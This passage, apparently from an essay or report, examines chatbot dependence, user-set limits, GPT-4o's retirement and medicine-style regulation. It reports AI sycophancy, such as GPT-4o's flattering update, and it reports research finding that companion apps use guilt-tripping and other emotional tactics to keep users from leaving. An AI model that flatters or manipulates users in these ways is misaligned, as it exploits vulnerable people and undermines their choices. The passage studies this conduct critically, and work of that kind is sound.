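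The result is weaker than it looks because the same automatic graders chose the replies and evaluated them. One person also compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the chosen ones in 14, which could easily be chance. The weights in the formula also reflect a judgement about paternalism. A developer who worried more about dependence than about pressure would set different weights and might select different replies.

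Training a model on written principles can have some effect on how readily it gives way. *SIGMA* reports training an open model on principles adapted from Claude's constitution. After the training, the model ended on the correct answer in 86.3% of cases where a user had challenged it, up from 84.2%. It did not become more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. But neither measure covers requests like the office worker's, where the user is entitled to help and may still regret getting it.

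### Judging from one conversation

Some people object that an assistant sees too little of a person's life to judge what is good for them. OpenAI concedes that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". The office worker may have a year's salary in the bank and a wife who has begged him since spring to leave his job. The assistant could then mistake a decision they made together for an outburst.

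An assistant can influence a user's choice even by staying silent. If an adviser reads someone's business plan and doesn't mention the rent, that person may conclude that the rent is fine. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as approval. Kassirer and colleagues suggest that people who get no recommendation suspect the adviser of lacking knowledge or holding something back. Defaults, such as a send button under a finished letter, also influence people.

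This reply shows that silence isn't neutral, but not that the assistant knows enough to overrule anyone. Its ignorance matters more when it refuses than when it mentions the bonus, because to refuse it has to be right about how the letter will affect the office worker's life, while to mention the bonus it only has to be right about his contract. He can then weigh that fact against everything the assistant doesn't know.

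The assistant can make even better use of what he knows by asking whether he wanted to leave before today's argument. Among people who say they had been planning to leave for months, perhaps 2% are making a mistake. That is below the 2.4% at which a pause breaks even, so the assistant should send the letter. Among people who first thought of leaving an hour ago, the share may be 30%, and a pause is well worth suggesting.

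This depends on people answering honestly and being able to judge their own situation. Someone in acute crisis may be unable to do so. Even though the assistant knows little about them, it may have good reason to withhold part of what they ask for and help them reach someone who can find out more.

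## Settings, limits and delays that people can choose

People who set their own limits can use what they know about their habits, whereas an assistant that suggests a pause has to guess whether the user needs one. Someone who has to get up at six could decide at lunch that his companion chatbot should stop at midnight. How much this helps depends on whether he bothers to set the limit and how easily he can lift it at one in the morning.

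### How a limit set in advance works

A commitment device works because people choose it while both the pleasure and the harm that follows are still in the future. In the earlier example, an extra hour of chat brings pleasure worth 10 and tiredness worth −14, and β is 0.6. The man values the hour at −2.4 at lunch and at 1.6 at one in the morning, so he would set a limit at lunch and lift it at night if he could.

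If he can lift the limit with one tap, it therefore does little more than remind him of his plan. But a limit he cannot lift at all would also stop him on the night he begins to talk about his father. A compromise is to let him lift it after a wait of twenty minutes, so that at one o'clock he is deciding whether to talk at twenty past. If the temptation lasts only a few minutes, present bias no longer favours that conversation, because it is in the future. He would value an ordinary hour at −2.4 and go to bed. If talking about his father is worth 20, he would value that hour at 0.6 × (20 − 14) = 3.6 and wait.

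The table shows what he does under each limit and what the hour is worth by the standard of his plan at lunch.

| Limit | Ordinary night | Night he talks about his father |
|---|---|---|
| He can lift it at once | Talks, −4 | Talks, +6 |
| He can lift it after a wait | Stops, 0 | Talks, +6 |
| He cannot lift it | Stops, 0 | Stops, and misses a gain of 6 |

Allcott and colleagues make a similar argument for phone apps such as One Sec and ScreenZen, which make people pause before they open another app. But the wait only helps if it outlasts the temptation. If the man would want to talk just as badly at twenty past one, he would sit through the twenty minutes and lose more sleep.

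#### People who misjudge themselves

A fully naive person sees no need for a limit, but someone who half understands the problem may do even worse. Suppose the man thinks he will multiply tomorrow's tiredness by 0.7 when he will really multiply it by 0.6. He expects the hour to seem worth only 0.2, so he arranges an immediate fine of 0.5 if he keeps talking. At one in the morning the hour seems worth 1.6, so he talks and pays the fine. He ends up 4.5 worse off, compared with 4 if he had not arranged the fine.

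*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports an experiment with 913 people in the Philippines. A bank offered a random half of them a savings account with fixed regular deposits and a penalty for falling behind, which they set themselves. Of those offered the account, 27% opened one, and 55% of these defaulted and paid penalties of about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after people opened the account, which is hard to explain by bad luck. People who seemed more aware of their self-control problems were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

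Yet the offer raised average bank savings by 429 pesos. People who didn't get the offer saved an average of 27 pesos. A company that looked only at the average would have called the account a success, although most people who opened one probably chose a penalty too small to hold them to their plan. Limits on screen time rarely involve money, so a failed limit would usually do a chatbot user much less harm.

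Shops and app stores sell few products whose only purpose is to restrict the buyer. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, lists web-blocking software and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand, and says he saved thousands of hours by deleting a chess app. He thinks people more often accept restrictions as part of something else they want, such as a job with deadlines. Employers don't advertise the deadlines, but people may join because earlier employees did well. A chatbot that wound down conversations at midnight might attract users in the same way if they could see that earlier users were better off, but that is much harder to see than a salary.

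### Trials of limits and delays

The best evidence here comes from the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues. A limit-setting tool reduced use of six popular apps by 22 minutes a day. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. People weren't paid to set limits, but 89% at some point set one that would have reduced their earlier use. In the final three weeks, after the last survey, 78% still had such limits.

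Allcott and colleagues also found that people would give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, though about 42% would give up nothing. The limits people chose would have cut 53 minutes a day from their original use across all apps. The actual reduction was smaller, mainly because people kept extending their limits.

About 12 of the 22 minutes moved to other apps on the same phone, where people were less likely to have set limits. Someone who limits one chatbot could likewise open another. People with the tool reported that they lost less sleep to their phones and less often used them longer than intended, but its effect on overall well-being was too small to distinguish from zero. On a combined survey measure of addiction and well-being, the benefits were two to three times as large for people who wanted to cut down at the start as for those who did not. This favors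 voluntary limits, since people who don't want one can leave it unset.

Take-up was probably high largely because the surveys led people step by step through setting limits that matched the use they considered ideal. At the start, only 23% had been moderately or very interested in limits. Most major platforms and devices already include similar tools, but few people use them, partly because companies put them deep in settings menus. A chatbot company that added a limit to such a menu should expect far fewer than 89% of its users to set one.

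The experiment also tested waits of different lengths. Some people could extend a limit immediately, while others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes or could not extend it at all. In June 2026 Allcott and colleagues were still working on this comparison with two other economists. Until they publish it, the average of 22 minutes is no guide to how long a wait has to be. The tools built into Apple and Google phones mostly let people override a limit at once, which appears to be the weakest design, based on the calculation above.

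A limit on a whole product can also block uses that nobody regrets. Choi and colleagues interviewed 11 people before building their assistant, which compares people's screens with their stated intentions. Eight had used blockers or time trackers, and seven of those were dissatisfied with them. One had to switch off a blocker to study on YouTube and then got distracted there. Limits on chatbots have the same problem, because a person may use the same assistant for correcting a spreadsheet and for company. A limit that applied only to conversations for company would be more precise, but the assistant would have to identify those conversations.

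### What AI products offer

#### Break reminders

OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) likens them to those on video streaming services and social networks. According to The New York Times, the idea came from research on people's emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The safety researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team to adopt the idea.

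With a reminder, the user still decides at the moment of temptation and can keep chatting with one tap, so it is not a commitment device. It may still help someone who has lost track of time, but someone who knows how late it is learns nothing new from it. A reminder would probably help that person more if they had written it earlier in the day, since they would then be reading their own reason for stopping.

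OpenAI has claimed that half of the teenagers who use ChatGPT for conversation take a break when reminded. The reminder may not be why they stopped, because every session ends eventually. If 45 out of 100 would have stopped within the same few minutes without it, the reminder changed the behaviour of five. The company could measure the reminder's effect by withholding it from a random group and comparing total use over the following day, which would also show whether people came back ten minutes later. Even then, the half who carried on might include most of those who had trouble stopping.

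#### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some people propose reminding users that they are talking to a machine. This should help anyone who has come to believe otherwise, but the harm may not come from a false belief. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery affected people even when they knew that an answer came from an AI.

People may become attached to a chatbot without believing it is a person. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the psychiatrist Andrew Gerber, who finds it unsurprising that people bond with chatbots, since they also form strong feelings for cars and houses. People have those feelings while knowing that a car or house is an object, so reminding users that a chatbot is not a person may not weaken their attachment.

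A reminder could also hurt. If one appeared while the man was describing the last week of his father's life, he might feel rebuffed and have nobody else awake to tell. Researchers could look for both benefit and harm by varying when the reminder appears and asking people afterwards how lonely they felt and whether they had contacted anyone else. Measuring only whether people remembered that the chatbot was a machine would miss any such harm.

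#### Personality, memory and age

By January 2026, people could choose a base style for ChatGPT, such as "Friendly", and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm (OpenAI, 2026). These settings let one product suit people with different tastes, and they are fairly safe to leave to users as long as they change only the tone. If a warmer setting also made ChatGPT more likely to call the restaurant plan excellent, the woman would be choosing less accurate advice without knowing it.

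A memory setting involves a similar trade-off. An assistant that remembers the man's complaints about being tired can remind him of them at midnight, but he may also find it harder to leave an assistant that remembers his father's name. He can turn memory off, though it would be hard for him to predict how that would change his evenings.

OpenAI also said in January that it was working towards a version of ChatGPT for people over 18, based on "treating adults like adults". To support this, it had introduced a system in most markets that predicts whether a user is under 18. An adult version can include content that the company withholds from teenagers. But being over 18 doesn't make a person less likely to regret a choice, so adults who use it may still want limits.

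Predicting age also burdens some adults. Suppose 10% of users are under 18, and the system recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. Out of 1,000 users, it would apply the teenage settings to 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of the people it restricted would be adults. The other ten teenagers would get the adult settings. These adults need an easy way to correct the mistake, and any proof of age they have to provide reduces their privacy.

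### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o is an example of a product that users wanted even though its maker, OpenAI, considered it worse for some of them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update because the model had become too flattering. In the August post that introduced break reminders, the company also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it described such failures as rare.

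In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that people would no longer have to pick a model for each task. Many users still wanted to choose. Fortune (2025) reported complaints that GPT-5 was colder and harsher, more like an "overworked secretary" than a friend. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would restore GPT-4o for some users.

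Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes Altman as writing that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology. He called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on for their work. According to Platformer, he also told reporters that few people had intense relationships with a particular model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users, and Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* objected that the $20 monthly fee left many vulnerable people without it. If GPT-4o was bad for some people, charging for it was a poor way to protect them, because those most attached to it had the strongest reason to pay.

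On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, that newer models now offered the warmth and help with creative ideas that people had missed, and that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used. OpenAI did not mention safety in the announcement.

The 0.1% figure is a weaker measure of demand than it seems, because people who didn't pay could not choose GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez put that share at roughly 100,000 people a day, based on an estimated 100 million daily users, which is still a large number. When OpenAI brought the model back, it promised "plenty of notice" before removing it again, as Built In's *How OpenAI Alienated Its Best Users With ChatGPT-5* reports. It later gave 15 days' notice, compared with the 90 days it gave users of another old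 model, o3, in May 2026.

#### The users' side

The protesters, some of whom used the slogan "#keep4o", told OpenAI that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and needed more time to move creative work to other models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they also disliked safeguards in the newer models that looked for possible health problems and discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. One wrote that any model could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". During a live podcast with Altman, a presenter said thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat.

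The clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users, especially socially excluded or neurodivergent people, might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. She thought many would cope with losing it, while others might grieve as they would for a friend. These were a clinician's expectations, not measurements of GPT-4o's users, but they make it hard to treat the protest as only a symptom of harm.

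Some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI still offered to developers through its API, a service that lets other software use a model. Technically skilled users could keep something close to GPT-4o this way, but without ChatGPT's newer safeguards. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April. Other users lost it altogether. On 11 March, OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1, one of the two models it had improved in response to the complaints, so anyone who had moved to it in February had to adapt again within four weeks.

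Retiring GPT-4o was not paternalism under the earlier definition if OpenAI acted only for the reasons it gave. If it also acted out of concern for attached users, not saying so made the decision harder to challenge. Had OpenAI claimed that GPT-4o was harming users, they could have responded by describing their own lives, but they had little to say against a figure of 0.1%.

OpenAI had already tried an option between keeping GPT-4o and removing it. It describes switching sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones, so that people could keep the model they liked for most purposes and be protected when they seemed to be in distress. But many of those attached to GPT-4o valued it most when they were upset, which is when a different model might have answered. OpenAI could have told people each time it switched models and, some months later, asked those who had left GPT-4o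 how they were getting on.

### Choices a setting can and cannot settle

A setting suits choices, such as a chatbot's tone, where people can see what they are getting and will soon find out whether they like it. Someone who finds a "Friendly" chatbot cloying can change its tone the same evening without changing it for anyone else.

A setting can also let people decide when to hear something unpleasant. The woman could ask for encouragement today and a full list of the plan's faults on Thursday, before she signs the lease. She would still put off the criticism, but only until a set day, and she would agree to hear it while the discomfort was still days away. With a permanent "praise only" setting, she couldn't judge what she was losing, because she wouldn't know which faults it hid.

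The office worker could similarly tell his assistant, during a calm week, to hold any message to his manager overnight. But few people expect to write a furious resignation letter, so hardly anyone would turn this on. A preview or short delay would reach more people if the company made it the default and let those who send many urgent messages turn it off. The company would be responsible for that default and could check whether people kept it.

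Some settings mainly move responsibility to the user. If a company trained its chatbot to prolong conversations and also offered a time limit, every user would have to notice the problem, find the limit and keep to it. The company could stop causing the problem by changing the training, but it could instead respond to complaints by pointing to the limit, even if almost nobody used it. To find out whether the limit was more than an excuse, the company could ask users whether they wanted to spend less time chatting, then check how many of those who said yes had used the limit to cut down.

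To use settings well, people also need a settled view of what is good for them. Allcott and colleagues suspect that many teenagers have not yet formed one about social media and so may see little use in limits. Someone in a crisis may have such a view from before it began but be unable to act on it. For both groups, the company's default matters more than the options it offers.

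## What is known about dependence on chatbots

A limit on chatbot use helps only people who can keep to it. Someone who is dependent on a chatbot has trouble controlling their use, feels distressed when it is unavailable and keeps using it despite harm. A person who chats for three hours a day, enjoys it and could stop is a heavy user but is not dependent.

### Criteria borrowed from gaming

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of chatbot addiction, so they mostly adapt the criteria for gaming disorder. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, describe the two main sets. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, lists nine signs of internet gaming disorder and requires at least five within twelve months. The ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, describes three features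 that typically last for a year: impaired control over gaming, giving it increasing priority over other activities, and continuing despite negative consequences.

The table applies the nine signs to chatbots, with the last three in one row.

| Sign | What a company's records can show | What someone has to ask the user |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Little | Whether they keep thinking about the chatbot at work or with friends |
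| Withdrawal | A rush of messages after an outage | How upset they were during it |
| Tolerance | Sessions that grow longer each month | Whether they need more time to get the same comfort |
| Loss of control | Limits that the user set and then lifted | Whether they wanted to stop and couldn't |
| Escape | Talk of stress or loneliness | Whether they chat to avoid a problem |
| Deception | Almost nothing | Whether they hide their use from their family |
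| Lost interests, harm to work or relationships, and use despite known problems | Whatever the user happens to mention | What they have given up, and why they carry on |

A company can measure heavy use precisely, but researchers rely on questionnaires for most other signs of dependence, and people may not notice or admit a problem. Attachment, an emotional bond with the chatbot, is distinct from both heavy use and dependence. The people who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o were clearly attached to it. Their distress is also one sign of dependence, but it doesn't show that they had lost control of their use or that the model was harming them.

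People also use the word "dependent" more loosely than clinicians do. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent did not, as a group, score as dependent on existing scales. Participants associated dependence with constant use, saving effort and handing tasks over, and some worried about losing their abilities. Someone who can no longer write an email without help has lost a skill, which may be a real problem but is not necessarily a compulsion. A survey that only asked young people whether they felt dependent would not distinguish between the two.

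### Trials with random assignment

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested whether the way people talk to a chatbot affects their loneliness and dependence (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a kind of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything the person liked).

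The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence (distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and problematic use (excessive, compulsive use with bad consequences). Neither the type of voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four in an analysis of all participants' weekly answers.

A separate analysis did find that emotional dependence was slightly lower with voice than with text, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale for the neutral voice and 0.11 points for the engaging voice. But this analysis seems to have counted several weekly answers from one person as if they came from different people. It lists 981 participants, while its degrees of freedom (a measure of how much independent data it has) match 4,905 answers. Counting answers this way would make the small differences look more certain than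 they are.

Both analyses also compare people who chatted for the same amount of time. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and those with text averaged 4.4, so this adjustment removes any effect a voice had by making people chat longer.

The trial's best-known result, that heavier users fared worse, is a correlation, because people chose how long to chat rather than being randomly assigned an amount of time. Those who chatted longer ended the month lonelier, spent less time with others and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both chat more and grow lonelier. The differences were also small. Each additional standard deviation of daily use was associated with a dependence score 0.03 to 0.11 points higher, depending on the analysis.

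On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbot use or something else, such as holidays, caused either change.

#### A companion chatbot against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to talk to the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the 155 people who finished showed no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

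Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey said they were still using it, compared with 62% of the word-game players (six and 26 people, from groups of 65). *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that this complicates the view that companions are inherently addictive. However, continued use does not in itself indicate a problem, since few people regret doing a crossword every morning. The trial also paid people to use Replika whether or not they wanted a companion, so its results apply more to newcomers than to people who seek one out.

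#### Attachment without dependence

In a third trial, run in 2024, Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. After five weeks, the first group had become more attached to the chatbot but no more dependent on it.

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 of the participants a year later. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant difference between the groups in dependence, problematic use or loneliness. But with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

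#### What these trials could miss

The trials tested light use. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who talk to a companion chatbot for an hour every night.

Serious harm to a few people can also barely change an average. Suppose 2% of the people with the engaging voice became dependent and their scores rose by 2 points, while nobody else's changed. The group's average would rise by only 0.04. In Fang and colleagues' weekly analysis, the difference between two voices had a standard error of about 0.03, so only a difference of about 0.06 or more would have been significant. The trial would probably have missed this harm, even though 2% of 100 million users would be two million people.

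### Who runs into trouble later

At the end of the 2024 trial, Suh and colleagues asked participants why they used AI: to get things done, for entertainment, for company, or to escape from stress and responsibilities. Stronger motivation of any of these kinds predicted more problematic use a year later. People who had used AI even slightly for company or escape scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not.

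People's reasons for using AI seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties statistically accounted for about 60% of the link between overall motivation and problematic use, compared with 18% for frequency of use. But the researchers measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they cannot say which came first. The two measures may also overlap, because the scale adapted for problematic use includes turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness. The researchers left out the scale's questions about distress without access and failed attempts to cut down because another questionnaire in the survey covered these.

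Older participants reported more problematic use. Loneliness, impulsivity and an existing mental-health condition did not predict it, though the sample was too small to rule out modest effects. Few people had serious problems. Only seven of the 114 participants scored above the middle of the scale, and none averaged as high as "somewhat agree". The survey may have missed some of the people most at risk, because those who dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental-health condition.

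*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the characters predicted lower well-being, and a fall in contact with other people partly explained the link. These people chose to use a companion themselves, so a lost friendship or a move to a new city could have caused both more chatting and lower well-being.

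About a quarter of the people who answered the second survey, 108 in all, no longer used chatbots. This means many regular users can stop, but the survey can't show how hard they found it, and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second time.

#### Heavy users of ChatGPT

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of it. The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses from ordinary users of ChatGPT's voice mode and from "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

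Very heavy users showed more signs of dependence. Yet power users and the comparison group answered most survey questions similarly, and only a minority of each saw ChatGPT as a friend. Power users were slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, although many people used voice mode on their phones. These results suggest that a company should look separately at its heaviest users, but that usage time alone would be a poor way to decide which of them need help.

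### Accounts from people who feel addicted

Shen and colleagues studied 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use. Many described signs that match the clinical criteria for addiction, such as conflict with the rest of life and relapse after trying to stop. The researchers found three patterns: escaping into role-play, treating a chatbot as a companion, and asking one question after another. Several cases involved sexual content. Replacing the chatbot with another activity seemed to help role-players most, so the right advice may differ from person to person.

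Some researchers attribute the attraction of chatbots to the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which people can get exactly what they want with almost no effort. A chatbot can continue any story at any hour, whereas a novel has a fixed ending and a friend is sometimes busy.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbot users' conversations, found that people often became dependent as they shared their problems and received support. One participant was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Taking away the chatbot would not relieve the loneliness that led this person to use it.

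Such accounts show that some people suffer, and how, but not how common this is. Shen and colleagues searched for posts about addiction, and people who use a chatbot happily or give it up easily have little reason to write one.

### Features that may keep people talking

Researchers suspect that several features make chatbots hard to leave. Shen and colleagues list unpredictable variation in replies, sympathetic and agreeable responses, text that appears immediately, and notifications. They also note that in 2025 Character.AI warned people trying to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". Flattery may add to the attraction, since the three-week experiment described earlier found that it weakened people's preference for confiding in friends and family. For most of these features, no randomised experiment has measured the effect on dependence.

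The best direct evidence concerns what a chatbot does when someone tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations in some datasets. A company can therefore often detect when a user means to stop.

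The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. Of the 1,200 chatbot replies they collected, 37% used one of six emotional tactics. Some made the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), some hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie, and some described physically holding the user back. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, five of the six apps used such tactics.

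In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these messages made people up to 14 times as active after saying goodbye. That figure is large partly because people normally do very little after a goodbye. If people normally sent one message for every ten goodbyes, 14 times as many would be only 1.4 messages per goodbye.

People stayed out of curiosity or to answer back in anger, not because they were enjoying themselves, and these reasons matter more than the multiple. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the messages made the conversation harder to stop without making it more worthwhile. The man who tells his chatbot at one in the morning that he needs to sleep may stay to hear one more secret without getting anything he would have chosen earlier in the day.

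The experiments measured single conversations, so they do not show that the tactics make people dependent. The tactics may even drive some people away, since participants exposed to them felt more manipulated, were more inclined to quit the app and were more likely to criticize it, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A company that judged its chatbot by session length would notice the extra messages but miss these reactions.

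### Benefits, and the risk of inventing an illness

Chatbots can relieve loneliness, at least briefly. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments in which companion chatbots did this, largely because people felt heard. Suh and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots built for mental-health care reduce depression and distress, though the long-term effects remain uncertain.

Comfort from a chatbot might reduce loneliness tonight but increase it over a year if people stop calling their friends. Suh and colleagues describe research that found this pattern among users of AI companions. But in Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who saw Replika as more human-like tended to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends. This correlation was based on people's own impressions, and their scores on a separate measure of social health did not change in the same way.

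Some psychologists think the talk of addiction has gone too far. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux argued in 2025 that people are not becoming "AIholic". According to Suh and colleagues, they would not treat intensive use as an illness without clear evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and trouble functioning. A programmer who consults an assistant all day might score highly on a question about being absorbed in it, yet be doing their job well. Similar objections to calling heavy use an addiction were raised about other technologies before ChatGPT.

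A mistaken label can also do harm. If a widow who talks to a chatbot each evening reads that she is an addict, she may feel ashamed and give up something that helps her. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the danger of treating everyday behaviour as a disorder, but reply that people with real problems also suffer if nobody recognises those problems. Both concerns are reasons to ask people whether they can control their use and whether it harms them before drawing conclusions from their hours of use.

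### How strong the case is, and for whom

The evidence that chatbots are addictive is weak for adults who use a general assistant for a few minutes a day. In the trial that compared emotional use of a chatbot with ordinary use of AI, dependence did not rise over five weeks. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the kind of chatbot people used made no clear difference to their dependence.

The evidence of dependence is stronger for people who use companion products heavily, or who turn to a chatbot mainly to escape or to manage their feelings. Some of them describe a loss of control that would count as dependence in any other setting, and the goodbye experiments show that companion apps can keep people chatting after they meant to stop. Fang and colleagues cite a report that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants such as ChatGPT, so the trials of light use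 may not apply to companion users. But nobody has measured how many of these users are dependent, or shown that the chatbot, rather than the loneliness that led them to it, caused the dependence.

The evidence is thinnest for teenagers. The trials recruited only adults, and much of what researchers know about younger users comes from forum posts.

Researchers would learn more from a trial among existing users than from another month of five-minute chats with new ones. As in the payment experiment suggested earlier, they could pay a randomly chosen half of a companion app's heavy users to stop for several weeks, and offer support to anyone who struggled. If those who stopped were distressed at first but later slept better, saw more of their friends and were glad they had stopped, that would be good evidence of dependence. If they were simply lonelier, the chatbot had probably been helping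 them.

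## Regulating assistants like medicines

If a pill might relieve loneliness in some people and deepen it in others, its maker would have to test it before selling it, but a company can usually launch a companion chatbot without any such test. Some people therefore want governments to treat these products "like drugs", which can mean two things. One is to treat them like medicines, which go on sale after a regulator has judged from evidence that they do enough good for people with a particular condition. A company would then have to show that its chatbot is good for people. The other is to treat them like tobacco and alcohol, which companies can sell because adults want them, without evidence of any benefit, while governments try to limit the harm with age limits, taxes and warnings.

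In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may go on sale. It also oversees medical devices, which can include software.

### The medicine model, step by step

#### A defined use

A regulator judges a medicine for a stated use. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical chatbot that the agency asked its outside advisers on digital health to consider in November 2025. Doctors would prescribe it as therapy for adults aged 22 or over who have major depression and are not already in therapy. With a use that narrow, researchers know whom to recruit and what to measure, and doctors know which patients it is not meant for.

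A general assistant has no single use. The same man may use it to correct a spreadsheet and to talk about his father's death. If it were regulated like a medicine, its maker would have to seek approval for each use or block the unapproved ones. Even a product with one official purpose is hard to limit to that purpose, because a conversation that begins with facts about sleep can end with advice to stop taking a tablet. Mondaq reports that the FDA is considering how to judge such shifts, and whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes a chatbot's advice any less directive.

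#### Trials before sale

It takes about nine years to bring a drug to market in the United States and seven to bring a medical device, according to Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025). GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for less than two years, and a regulator could have learned little about its flattering April 2025 update from a trial of an earlier version.

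The FDA lets makers of AI devices submit a plan in advance for the updates they expect to make. These plans work better for small, foreseeable changes than for a new model. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the agency's advisers that systems that change constantly are nearly impossible to evaluate.

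Everyone in one arm of a drug trial also takes the same compound, whereas every user of a chatbot gets different replies. Suppose testers read 3,000 conversations and find no dangerous replies. By a standard rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that dangerous replies occur in fewer than about one conversation in 1,000. An assistant that has 100 million conversations a day could still give dangerous replies in up to 100,000 of them. The rule assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones.

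The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, proposes a way round this problem: assessing devices much as doctors are assessed. No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so medical schools and licensing boards test a doctor's knowledge and then watch the doctor practise. For devices, Mondaq explains, benchmark tests would replace the exams. The maker would then confirm that the device works in practice, for example by running it on past cases or alongside clinicians who don't act on its output. For the riskiest devices, the FDA might expect a randomised trial.

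Assistants are like doctors in the range of cases they see, but less like them in how they change over time, because a company can replace an assistant overnight with a different one under the same name.

#### Approval on benefit against risk

Regulators accept severe side effects from a cancer drug if it helps people live longer. To make that judgement they need an agreed measure of benefit, such as survival for cancer or a symptom score for depression. A companion chatbot might make people less lonely and give them pleasure but leave them with less time for friends, and there is no agreed way to weigh these effects against each other. Pleasure is probably the main reason people use companion chatbots, but it is the benefit a medicines regulator has least reason to count.

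Medicine also uses prescriptions to manage products that help most people and badly hurt a few. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, a chatbot makes 900 better off by 1 unit and 100 worse off by 12. The total is 900 − 1,200 = −300, so a regulator should keep it off general sale. Now suppose doctors prescribe it and turn away 70 of the 100 people it would hurt, along with 90 of the others by mistake. The total becomes 810 − 360 = +450, so the chatbot is worth approving for prescription. AI assistants have no equivalent of the prescribing doctor, and adding one would mean that adults needed permission to talk to an assistant.

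#### Labels and doses

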